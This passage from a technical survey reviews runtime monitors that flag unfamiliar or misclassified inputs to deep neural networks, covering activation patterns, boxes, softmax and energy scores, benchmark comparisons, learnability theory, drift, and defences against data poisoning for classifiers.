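Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, recorded much less about each input. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. The monitor notes only whether each unit in a layer near the output is on or off:

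bit = 1 if the unit's value is above 0, otherwise 0

After training, the engineers run the training images through the network and store the pattern of bits for each image it classifies correctly. In operation, the monitor checks whether a new image's pattern is among those stored for the predicted class, and raises a warning if it isn't.

Exact matching would reject too many inputs, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ places. If the stored pattern is 001 and γ is 1, it accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000. With 40 units, γ = 2 and one stored pattern, it accepts 821 of about a trillion possible patterns.

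The first test used handwritten digits and a layer of 40 units. The network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The last column in the table follows from that rate and the other columns.

| Places that may differ (γ) | Images rejected | Rejected images that were misread | Misread images caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% |

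Cheng and colleagues emphasised that with γ = 2 the monitor rarely gives a warning, and that nearly a third of its warnings are right. But at this setting it misses 84% of the errors.

The second test, on German traffic signs, went better. The researchers monitored only the stop sign and a quarter of the layer's 84 units, those with the most influence on the result. When they raised γ from 0 to 3, the rejection rate fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, while the share of images that were both rejected and misclassified fell only from about 3.3% to 2.5%. Both tests used images of the same kinds as the training data, so they measured how well the monitor finds errors on familiar data but didn't show whether it detects new kinds of object.

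The monitor stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact form of lookup table. Lookup time grows only in proportion to the number of units, but in practice the diagram can hold no more than about 200 of them. A warning guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class had a pattern within γ places of the input's pattern. The network's answer may still be correct, as it was for most of the warnings in the digit test.

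### Boxes around familiar values

An on-off bit discards how strongly a unit responds. A unit that normally outputs 0.1 and suddenly outputs 50 keeps the same bit. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, stored the smallest and largest value of each unit instead. These limits form a box, and the monitor accepts an input if

smallest value ≤ new value ≤ largest value

for every unit. In their small example with two units, the box for one class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The monitor accepts (0.03, 0.30) and rejects (0.03, 0.45). Since images of one class may form several groups, the program first sorts them into clusters and draws a separate box around each.

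They also tried balls, which resemble the spheres of SVDD, but found them too coarse, because a ball has the same radius in every direction while the units in a layer have different ranges. Octagons, which add limits on pairs of units, fit the data more tightly but took 121 seconds, compared with 2 for boxes. Boxes on four layers also did better than octagons on one. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) compared other shapes and also kept boxes, partly because they take less computation.

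This simple box limits each value separately, so it accepts unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, as separate limits on speed and angle of attack would. The Mahalanobis distance can reject these combinations.

Henzinger and colleagues simulated new kinds of object by training networks on some of the classes in a collection and testing them on all of them. They used digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 objects and traffic signs. When there were few known classes, boxes worked well and a threshold on the network's confidence did poorly. With five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all the false alarms on the test images.

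In one version of the test, the researchers also fitted the boxes to test images of the known classes, to imitate a monitor that had seen enough data. This eliminated the false alarms, but a box accepts every point used to draw it, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would treat new images. Enough data can also be hard to get. The traffic signs had fewer than 1,000 training images per class, so the researchers had to use coarser boxes and enlarge them by 10%.

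The box monitor checked four layers of the digit network for 10,000 images in about 2 seconds on a laptop, while the activation-pattern monitor took 17 seconds for a single layer. On a layer of 84 units, the activation-pattern monitor ran out of memory. A box stores only two numbers per unit, however many training images there are.

### Allowing for small changes

When Cheng tried such monitors on a laboratory race track, small changes in daylight set off false alarms. He then calculated, for each training image, the range of values each unit could take if every input value changed by up to a chosen amount Δ, and had the monitor store that whole range.

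For example, if a unit calculates 2a − b and a training input has a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the unit's value is 0.8. If a and b may each change by 0.1, the value can be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1, and the box must include that whole range. An activation-pattern monitor handles the same problem by ignoring a unit's bit for that image if the range crosses the on-off threshold. In a deep network, a program computes the ranges layer by layer. The computed ranges may be wider than necessary, but they include every possible value.

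The monitor therefore can't raise an alarm on any input within Δ of a training image. On the race track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 20 images a second, that would be about one and a half false alarms a minute instead of seven. The detection rate for darkness, a construction site and ice on the track stayed roughly the same, though Cheng gave no figures for it and called the evaluation preliminary. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised a warning.

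Engineers do this calculation when they build the monitor, so it adds no computation in operation. However, the guarantee requires the monitor to accept every small change, including one that makes the network give the wrong answer.

All of these monitors check one input at a time. *Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) proposed one that can also detect a gradual change in the environment. It reduces each layer to a few features, divides their values into ranges, and records in a table how often the ranges occur together. A rare combination points to an outlier. If common combinations begin to occur in different proportions than in training, the network may be working in a new environment, even though no single input looks strange.

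### A monitor that asks for labels

The F-15's filter had to decide from the data alone whether a novelty was useful. Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger (2021), in *Into the Unknown*, gave that decision to a person. Their monitor measures how far an input lies from the centre of the nearest cluster in the predicted class:

distance = largest value of |centre − new value| ÷ radius, over all units

where the radius is half the width of the cluster's box for that unit, or a little more if the centre is off to one side. The threshold starts at 1. Suppose a cluster has its centre at (2, 5) and radii of 1 and 2. A point at (3.5, 6) has ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, so its distance is 1.5 and the monitor asks a person for the correct label.

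If the person confirms the network's answer, the warning was a false alarm. Once fewer than 90% of the warnings are right, the program moves the cluster centres and raises the threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × samples required ÷ samples collected

With twice as many samples as required, the threshold in the example rises from 1 to 1.25. If the person names a class the network doesn't know, the program saves the image. Once it has enough of these images, it trains a copy of the network to recognise the new class. For the handwritten digits, about 300 images were enough to start.

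The researchers tested the system on five collections of images. The network could initially recognize about half of the classes, and the monitor could get labels for 5% of the images, or 10% for the collection of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows how many of the warnings were right.

| Images | Active monitor | Boxes | Softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 60% | 71% |
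| Clothing | 74% | 54% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 objects | 75% | 61% | 53% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% |
| Letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% |

The active monitor did best on four of the five. It learned all ten digits but only 37 of the 43 traffic signs. Because the adapted network learned the new classes from few examples, it was less accurate than a network trained on all the classes from the start. On CIFAR-10, it was right on 54% of the test images, compared with 79% for the fully trained network.

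At first, about half of the inputs came from unknown classes, a far larger share than most systems would receive. If only one input in 1,000 came from an unknown class, the 81% in the table would fall to about 0.4% at the same detection and false alarm rates. Lukina and colleagues listed rare novelties as future work.

Checking an input is quick, but adapting the network and its monitor takes time. Retraining the network took between 19 seconds and 6 minutes on average, and rebuilding the monitor for CIFAR-10 took about 41 minutes. Delays this long could be acceptable for a household robot that can wait for an answer, but not for an aircraft that has just lost half an aileron.

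Every monitor inside the network depends on the features the network has learned. Such a monitor can detect a new kind of object or an unusual combination of familiar features. But if the network has learned to recognise lorries only as large boxes on a road, a shipping container that has fallen onto the road may produce ordinary lorry features, and the monitor may miss it. The choice of layer also matters, and Ferreira and colleagues found no agreed rule for choosing one.

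### Softmax confidence and energy

The simplest monitor for a deep classifier uses the network's confidence, much as Chow's rule did. Hendrycks and Gimpel made it the standard baseline in a 2016 paper. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

softmax for class i = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ)

The monitor rejects the input if the largest of these is below a threshold.

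Like Chow's rule, the monitor is weak at detecting new kinds of object, because training pushes the network towards confident answers and doesn't make it less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three kinds of clothing and found that it still tended to put nearly all its confidence in one or two classes when they showed it a fourth kind, so they had to use thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99. In Ren and colleagues' tests, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.734 for detecting digits among clothing and 0.634 for detecting the new bacteria.

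One improvement, ODIN, slightly changes the input and divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. With a temperature of 10, logits of (10, 0, 0) become (1, 0, 0), and the confidence falls from 0.9999 to 0.58. Dividing by the temperature spreads out scores that were crowded near 1. In the same tests, ODIN scored 0.752 on the digits, and a modified version scored 0.697 on the bacteria. Averaging the outputs of 20 separately trained classifiers scored 0.857 on the digits and 0.695 on the bacteria, but took twenty times the computation.

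The energy score uses the logits differently. Ferreira and colleagues credit it to a group led by another Liu, not the Liu of the F-15 studies, who questioned whether softmax could measure uncertainty reliably. At a temperature of 1,

energy = −log Σ exp(zⱼ)

A monitor treats low energy, meaning a large negative number, as a sign of familiar data and rejects inputs whose energy is too high.

| Logits | Largest softmax value | Energy |
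|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 0.9999 | about −10 |
| (20, 10, 10) | 0.9999 | about −20 |
| (10, 10, 0) | 0.50 | about −10.7 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.58 | about −1.6 |

The first two rows have identical softmax values because adding 10 to every logit multiplies every term in the softmax formula by the same factor, which cancels out. The energy still depends on the overall level of the logits. A softmax monitor therefore can't distinguish the two inputs at any threshold, but an energy monitor with a threshold of −15 accepts the second and rejects the first.

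Softmax gives low confidence for both inputs in the last two rows, but their energies suggest that the third has strong evidence for two classes, as a familiar but ambiguous image might, while the fourth has little evidence for any. A designer might send the third to a person who can choose between the two classes, and treat the fourth as possibly a new kind of object.

That reading of the energy isn't guaranteed to be right, however. The usual training method scores a network only on its softmax values, which are the same for logits of (10, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 10). It therefore doesn't directly require familiar images to have higher logits overall. Whether they do has to be tested for each network.

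Both scores take only a few operations per class, far less computation than any other monitor for a deep network. However, they apply only to classifiers. A network like the F-15's, which outputs a correction rather than a class, has no softmax values to check and needs something like the Confidence Tool's error bars. A classifier's output also leaves out most of the information in its inner layers. ViM, another method that Ferreira and colleagues describe, therefore combines the logits with a score from the features, so it can reject an image with unusual features even when the network classifies it with high confidence.

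## What comparative tests and theory showed about monitors, 2018 to 2026

Researchers who invented monitors for deep networks mostly tested them on networks and outliers they chose themselves, so the published scores were hard to compare. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019) proposed a common test in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, where a "supervisor" is a monitor that gives each input an abnormality score. They fixed six pairings of familiar and unfamiliar images, required monitors to be compared on the same network, and measured each monitor in seven ways.

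### What a good AUROC can hide

The framework's first test was on softmax confidence. The monitored network, VGG16, sorted images into CIFAR-10's ten classes with 91.9% accuracy. The foreign images came from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and the test used 10,000 images from each dataset.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.857 |
| Detection rate at a false alarm rate of 5% | 28.4% |
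| Share of rejected images that were foreign, with 95% of foreign images caught | 62.3% |
| Share of all images the monitor could accept and still restore 91.9% accuracy | 22.6% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.857, the monitor missed more than 70% of the foreign images at a tolerable false alarm rate. The third row implies that catching 95% of them would have meant rejecting about 57% of the familiar images. A monitor that separated the two collections perfectly could have accepted half of all the images in the last row. The network also made mistakes on some of the images the monitor scored as most normal, so even a very strict threshold would have let errors through.

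Part of the difficulty came from the test itself. Tiny ImageNet includes some animals and vehicles that are also in CIFAR-10, and the test counted a miss when the monitor accepted one of them.

In the second trial, which used simulated driving, Henriksson and colleagues trained an autoencoder on pictures of a sunny motorway and tested it on fog and on city streets. The autoencoder had an AUROC of 1 in both cases. Plots showed that the scores for city streets were closer to those for normal pictures than the scores for fog were, which leaves less room for error in setting the threshold. The AUROC does not reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. The test had just 788 normal pictures, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 0.4%.

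### The same monitor on different networks

How well a monitor that reads a network's output performs depends on how that network was trained. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks*, trained VGG16 and the newer DenseNet in three ways each. After every tenth pass through the training data, they tested two monitors, softmax confidence and OpenMax. OpenMax compares the network's output with typical outputs for each class and moves part of the score to an extra "unknown" class.

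Monitors generally worked better on more accurate networks. As DenseNet's accuracy rose from 89.8% to 93.1% and then 94.6%, the AUROC of softmax confidence rose from 0.824 to 0.848 and then 0.875. With VGG16, however, the last improvement raised accuracy from 91.2% to about 92%, while the AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.814. On the most accurate versions of the networks, the monitors also scored more foreign images as very normal. Henriksson and colleagues attributed this to classes shared by the two image collections and to overfitting, in which a network adapts so closely to its training images that it becomes overconfident on others.

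With the most accurate DenseNet, OpenMax had an AUROC of 0.86 but detected no foreign images at a false alarm rate of 5%. Tied scores are a likely cause. If, for example, 6% of the familiar images share the highest abnormality score with many foreign ones, any threshold that catches those foreign images also rejects the tied familiar ones, which puts the false alarm rate above 5%.

In *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022) extended the study to four networks, three monitors and three sets of foreign images. The table gives the AUROC of softmax confidence.

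| Network | Tiny ImageNet | House numbers | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.867 | 0.953 | 0.990 |
| VGG16 | 0.849 | 0.893 | 0.330 |
| Wide ResNet, depth 28 | 0.876 | 0.888 | 0.977 |
| Wide ResNet, depth 40 | 0.865 | 0.895 | 0.838 |

Random noise, which ought to be the easiest of the three to detect, activated VGG16 more strongly than real photographs did. The network therefore gave confident answers, and the monitor ranked the noise as more normal than the photographs. ODIN, which adjusts the input and the temperature, did even worse on this test, with an AUROC of 0.055. ODIN came first in six of the twelve combinations of network and foreign images, plain softmax confidence in five and OpenMax in one, even though the researchers had tuned ODIN and OpenMax for each network and softmax confidence has no settings to tune.

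The instability within a single training run is more worrying for an engineer. The AUROC varied by as much as 10 points out of 100 on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers between versions of the network whose accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Softmax confidence varied too, so poor tuning can't be the whole explanation. If a manufacturer retrains a car's network, the old test results for the monitor no longer apply, even if the network's accuracy stays the same.

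### A ranking for each kind of outlier

*Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) is a tool that automates such comparisons. It includes 19 monitors, creates outliers by altering familiar images, and tunes a monitor for a goal the user sets. The table shows some of the AUROC values for a network trained on handwritten digits. GradNorm is a score based on the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to changes in its weights.

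| Test images | Energy | Softmax confidence | GradNorm | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with random noise | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| Digits with higher contrast | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Digits with inverted colours | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Japanese characters | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GradNorm was the best monitor on noise, but it ranked every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones. An engineer whose camera might produce inverted pictures would miss this failure if they looked only at the average over the four rows.

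Some of the tool's other low scores look like software errors. When one logit is much larger than the rest, the energy is almost exactly minus that logit, so a monitor based on the largest logit should rank images in nearly the same order as one based on energy. But in *Monitizer*'s results, the two monitors' AUROC values add up to 0.99 or 1.00 for all twelve kinds of outlier (0.82 and 0.18 on Japanese characters, for example). A reversed sign in one of the scores would produce this pattern.

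Results also depended on the processor. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 1.00 on inverted digits when run on a graphics processor, but 0.12 on an ordinary processor. Azeem and colleagues traced this to rounding differences of about a millionth, which a standard function for calculating the covariance matrix magnified enormously. A monitor tested on a workstation could therefore perform differently on a car's computer.

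Tuning changed the ranking again. The researchers tuned four monitors to detect photographs among digits while accepting at least 70% of the digits. A monitor that models each unit's values with a bell curve caught 99% of the photographs, and the energy monitor caught 17%. These rates are not directly comparable, because the bell-curve monitor rejected 29% of the digits and the energy monitor only 3%. When the researchers tuned for Japanese characters instead, and searched the energy monitor's settings more systematically, it overtook the bell-curve monitor on noisy, blurred and rotated digits.

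Designers can therefore get a much better monitor by tuning it for the outliers they expect. But one-class methods such as SVDD were appealing because engineers could fit them without knowing what would go wrong. A monitor tuned for fog loses some of that advantage, and its performance on fog is weak evidence of how well it would detect other outliers.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

All these comparisons mainly measure how well a monitor tells familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should instead detect the inputs a network gets wrong. Ferreira and colleagues later argued the same.

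One of their examples shows the difference. A network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and 80.4% after the researchers brightened them by a factor of 2. For a mix of 10,000 original images and 10,000 brightened ones, those rates would give the following result.

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar (original) | 9,370 | 630 |
| Unfamiliar (brightened) | 8,040 | 1,960 |

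A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject the whole bottom row, discarding 8,040 correct answers to stop 1,960 errors. It would also let through the 630 errors in the top row. A perfect error detector would reject only the right-hand column.

It is also unclear where the line between the rows belongs. Accuracy falls to 55.2% at a factor of 3 and to 37.9% at a factor of 4, but nothing in the images marks the factor at which they become foreign. Guérin and colleagues suggest that one could call a set of images foreign when the network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition is clear, but it depends on the network and applies only to a whole set, so it can't determine whether a single image is foreign.

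They then measured how well a perfect detector of foreign data would catch a network's errors, using 27 foreign or altered data sets and two networks. They knew which images were foreign, so they could simulate the detector's decisions without building it. When the foreign images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share for altered images and deliberate attacks, and the network had correctly classified many of the images it rejected.

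Even the figure for new objects makes detectors look too good, because it depends on how many new objects the test contains. Suppose the network makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images, and the test adds 10,000 images of new objects, on which every answer must be wrong. A perfect detector of new objects catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. With only 100 new objects for every 10,000 familiar ones, the same detector catches 100 of 730 errors, or 14%.

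The choice of target also affected which monitor looked best. The box monitor of Henzinger and colleagues clearly caught the largest share of errors, but it did not stand out at catching foreign images. Guérin and colleagues improved a basic version of it by leaving out misclassified training images. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and these were often outliers that stretched the boxes. The change raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

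Other researchers have adopted this target. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects wrong predictions and accepts correct ones, regardless of the inputs' distribution. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same distinction to camera-assisted aircraft landing and treats unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error.

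### Features the network never needed

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept that someone may want to detect foreign data, but argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is the wrong tool. A network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning what separates a cat from a dog. When they tested a network trained on those three classes with images of dogs, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, close to guessing.

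To estimate how much of the monitors' error a better monitor could fix, researchers trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, data a real monitor would not have. The classifier still could not separate the two fully. With the largest network they tested, which had learned from images collected across the internet, its AUROC on a difficult set was still more than 0.05 below a perfect score. The researchers call this remaining error irreducible, which is a little too strong because their classifier could draw only flat boundaries and a curved one might do better. Existing monitors still did much worse than this classifier.

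A second problem with scores based on the network's output is that they measure doubt about which class is correct. A familiar photograph that shows both a desk and a lamp has two reasonable labels, so the network's output is rightly uncertain. These scores separated such photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network can also give a confident output for a foreign image. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images. On average, the output-based scores missed more than 60% of the foreign images.

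The result was similar for text. A language model judged with 96.3% accuracy whether one sentence followed from another. On sentence pairs from a different collection, SNLI, the monitors failed to flag more than 95%. This failure is less serious than it seems, because SNLI sets the same task and the model may have answered many of the pairs correctly. A monitor that rejected every pair would then have rejected those correct answers too.

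Li and colleagues also examined the usual remedies:

- Training a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images helped it to detect most other foreign images. But it lowered the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only when the examples resembled what came later. A network learned keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It then recognised bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.
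- Some monitors measure how much the networks that would fit the training data disagree. More training data leaves less room for disagreement, even about foreign inputs, and in one test this kind of monitor got worse as the data grew.

Their argument against density models is mathematical. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is foreign are proportional to

p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x | familiar)

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign readings one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that has learned the familiar curve exactly rejects readings far from 0 on either side, and its AUROC is about 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its centre far below zero, simply treats higher readings as more abnormal. Its AUROC is about 0.921, the best possible here.

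### In defence of detecting the unfamiliar

The last example depends on knowing where the foreign readings lie. If they were centred on −2, the badly wrong model would have an AUROC of 0.079, while the accurate one would keep its 0.855. An engineer who doesn't know which way a sensor will fail therefore has good reason to prefer the accurate model. But the example shows that this engineer will detect foreign readings less well than one who knows the direction, even with a better density model.

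A network's test results apply only to inputs similar to those it was tested on. An accuracy of 99% on daylight images does not show how often the network will be right at night. EASA's call for input monitoring follows the same reasoning. A monitor judged by errors has the same limitation, since engineers can count errors only on images that somebody has collected and labelled. And a correct answer does not show that an input is safe to learn from.

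The two camps disagree less in practice than the titles of their papers suggest. Guérin and colleagues say that most methods developed for foreign data can detect errors without modification, and they want tests to include foreign data. They oppose treating success on foreign data as proof of safety. When the foreign data are new kinds of object, every answer the network gives is wrong, so detecting foreign data and detecting errors differ only on familiar data that the network gets wrong.

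Li and colleagues deny that a classifier's features can be relied on to detect new classes at all, while Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, say that such detection works reasonably well in practice. The tests give some support to both views, since the same kind of monitor can score above 0.95 on house numbers and close to 0.5 on dogs, depending on whether the network happened to learn the relevant features.

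### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied the problem with PAC ("probably approximately correct") theory. In this theory, a problem is learnable if a method, given enough training data, will very probably come close to the best result that any rule under consideration could achieve. Detection is hard to learn because the test data include foreign examples that are absent from the training data. Fang and colleagues found a condition that every learnable case must satisfy and used it to prove that detection is not learnable in several settings.

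An example shows why overlap causes trouble. Suppose familiar readings are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and half of the readings in use are foreign. If the foreign readings all lie between 9 and 10, the best monitor rejects everything in that range. It catches every foreign reading but also rejects a tenth of the familiar ones, so it is wrong on 5% of all readings. If the foreign readings all lie between 0 and 1, the best monitor rejects that range instead.

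The training data are the same in both worlds, so the learning method cannot distinguish them. If it rejects readings from 9 to 10 and the foreign readings lie between 0 and 1, it is wrong on 55% of readings. If it rejects both intervals, it is wrong on 10% in either world, twice the best possible rate. If the foreign readings could lie in any of the ten unit intervals, a method that guarded against every case would have to reject everything. Adding a million familiar readings to the training data would not help, because they carry no information about the foreign ones.

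The problem becomes easy if the foreign readings always lie outside the familiar range, because the monitor can accept everything between the smallest and largest training readings. It then catches every foreign reading and, with n training readings, wrongly rejects an average of 2 ÷ (n + 1) of the familiar data, or about 0.2% for 1,000 readings.

This success also depends on knowing that the familiar readings form one unbroken range. If they ran from 0 to 4 and from 6 to 10, the same monitor would accept foreign readings between 4 and 6. A more flexible monitor could accept only readings close to a training reading, but it would need enough data to tell a real gap from a chance gap in the training data.

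Garov and Chaudhuri showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of data that is enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. In the example with the gap, a monitor can find a gap of any given width with enough readings, but no fixed number of readings is enough for every width.

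The relaxed guarantee is of limited use to an engineer because nobody knows the width of the gap in advance, so it can't show whether the 800 frames that Liu and colleagues used for the F-15 were enough. The impossibility theorems don't rule out every real monitor. Fang and colleagues point out that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and they offer theoretical support for several existing methods. A designer can apply the theory by stating which outliers the monitor should catch and checking whether they overlap with normal data in the measurements it uses. If a failing sensor produces readings identical to normal ones, the designer needs to add another sensor.

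### When normal conditions drift

These theories assume that the distribution of familiar data stays the same. In use, it shifts when a lens gets dirty, a road surface wears or a hospital replaces its scanner. Such shifts affect the monitor as well as the network. Ferreira and colleagues describe them as a cause of declining network performance over time.

Suppose a monitor accepts readings within two standard deviations of their original average, and the average then drifts upward by a tenth of a standard deviation each month. If the readings follow a bell curve and are all harmless, the false alarm rate rises as follows.

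| Months since fitting | Acceptable readings rejected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 30 | 84% |

Refitting the monitor each month to recent data would keep the rate near 4.6%. But the monitor would also adapt to a failing sensor, as an SVDD boundary refitted in flight might. After 30 months the sensor would be wrong by three standard deviations, and the alarm rate would hardly have changed. The readings alone cannot show which kind of drift is happening. Engineers need something that doesn't drift with the readings, such as a second instrument, a regular check against a known reference, or outer limits that refitting can't move.

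Refitting only to accepted readings also raises the false alarm rate, even if nothing drifts. The monitor has already removed the extremes, so the accepted readings have a smaller spread than the full set. Limits of two standard deviations calculated from them are narrower and reject more readings next time. In this example, the false alarm rate rises from 4.6% to 7.9% after one refit and 10% after two, and eventually settles near 15%. To prevent this, somebody has to review the rejected readings and put the harmless ones back.

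A monitor can also look at groups of inputs. Guérin and colleagues note that the share of foreign inputs in consecutive data could reveal a drop in performance over time. A rise from 5% to 16% over ten months is easy to see on a chart, though no single alarm looks unusual. An engineer still needs correct labels for some of the new data to find out whether the network's answers have become worse.

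### From test images to working systems

Laboratory tests usually draw their images from separate collections and present them one at a time. Each image from a car's camera closely resembles the last, so a monitor that misses a hazard in one frame may go on missing it for seconds. Henriksson and colleagues noted that their driving images came in sequences and that a monitor could use the earlier images, but the monitors they tested did not. They made their fog images by adding fog to the normal test images with software. Real fog also changes how other drivers behave, wets the lens and may disturb other sensors.

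The tests also count a rejected picture as a success without checking whether the car had time to brake or whether its fallback worked in the same fog. Image tests also can't settle whether a system gains any safety when one deep network supervises another, a doubt Henriksson and colleagues raised. Two networks trained on the same pictures may fail on the same inputs.

ISO/PAS 21448, an automotive specification published in 2019, covers hazards from functions that perform poorly even though nothing has broken. Henriksson and colleagues argued that following its process should lead a manufacturer to require a monitor for a car's vision network. But they said such monitors were not yet understood well enough for the process to move on to verification.

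Ferreira and colleagues cite the disengagement reports of major driverless car companies, which record when the automation gave up control, as evidence that weather and lighting affect perception on the road. But these reports don't give a monitor's detection rate, and neither does a log of alarms, which leaves out the hazards that the monitor accepted. To find those, a company would have to check a random sample of accepted inputs by hand. If one accepted input in 10,000 were a missed hazard, its staff would need to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

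## Screening against deliberate attacks on data, 2008 to 2026

Checking a sample of accepted inputs can show how often a monitor misses accidental hazards, because accidents don't depend on what the monitor accepts. But an attacker can search for a kind of data that the monitor accepts and keep using it, so a monitor that missed one input in 10,000 over a year of ordinary use might miss every input in an attack the next day. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) point out in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that the range of possible attacks is almost limitless, so a defence that stops every known attack in tests may still fail against a new one.

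Attackers can contaminate the data a network learns from, or alter an input to a trained network so that the network gives a wrong answer. Contaminating the data can be as easy as opening an account with a service that trains on its users' data.

### Removing outliers before training

Data sanitization is the removal of suspicious points from a dataset before training. In a 2008 paper, Cretu and colleagues used it to clean the training data of anomaly sensors, and Steinhardt and colleagues cite that paper for the approach.

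The simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose a filter accepts only points within 3 units of the true mean, and an attacker supplied 3% of the points it accepts. If the clean points average to the true mean, the attacker can move the estimate by at most 0.03 × 3, or 0.09. Without the filter, the same share of points 1,000 units from the true mean would move it by 30. The filter limits how much harm each of the attacker's points can do, even if it doesn't recognise any of them.

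Steinhardt and colleagues extended this reasoning to classifiers. They assumed that the attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and can add points but not change existing ones. The defender removes points that lie too far from the average of their class, then chooses the model with the smallest total loss on the rest, where the loss is a penalty for bad predictions. For any reference model one cares to pick,

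average loss on clean data ≤ reference model's average loss on clean data + ε × its largest loss on any point the filter accepts

where ε is the number of contaminated points divided by the number of clean ones. Suppose the reference model has an average loss of 0.02 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any acceptable point. With ε at 0.03, its total comes to at most 0.02 + 0.06, or 0.08 per clean point. Training picks the model with the smallest total, so the trained model's total can't be higher than 0.08. No loss is negative, so the part that comes from clean data can't be higher either. A program then searches for the reference model that gives the lowest bound, and in the process constructs an attack that shows how close the bound is to the real worst case.

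The guarantee assumes that the data set is large enough for the loss on the training data to be close to the loss on new data, and that the clean points the filter removes by mistake have little effect on the model. The method also requires a convex loss, meaning that training can't get stuck at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Deep networks don't meet this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Engineers also need clean data to calculate the bound, so it is a tool for comparing defences at the design stage.

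The researchers tested linear classifiers on two image tasks and two text tasks. The table leaves out spam detection, one of the text tasks. For the table's first three rows, the filter used the true class averages, which nobody would know in practice.

| Task | Contaminated data added | Averages used by the filter | Test error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | true | at most 4% |
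| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | true | at most 4% |
| Favourable and unfavourable reviews | 3% | true | 23%, up from 12% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | from contaminated data | 40%, up from 1% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | from contaminated data | 22%, up from 1% |

The 4% figures are the worst results from the attacks the researchers tried. The certified limits, which hold for every attack if the assumptions are right, were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs.

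The filter did badly on the film reviews even with the true average of each class. The reviews contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether the writer liked the film, and the averages of the two classes lie close together. The filter therefore had to accept data from a large region, so many different poisoned examples could pass.

### Filters fitted to contaminated data

In the last two rows of the table, the attacker can influence the filter as well as the classifier. The contaminated points shift the class averages, and the filter then accepts points that it should have rejected. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image tasks were safe at up to 5% contamination.

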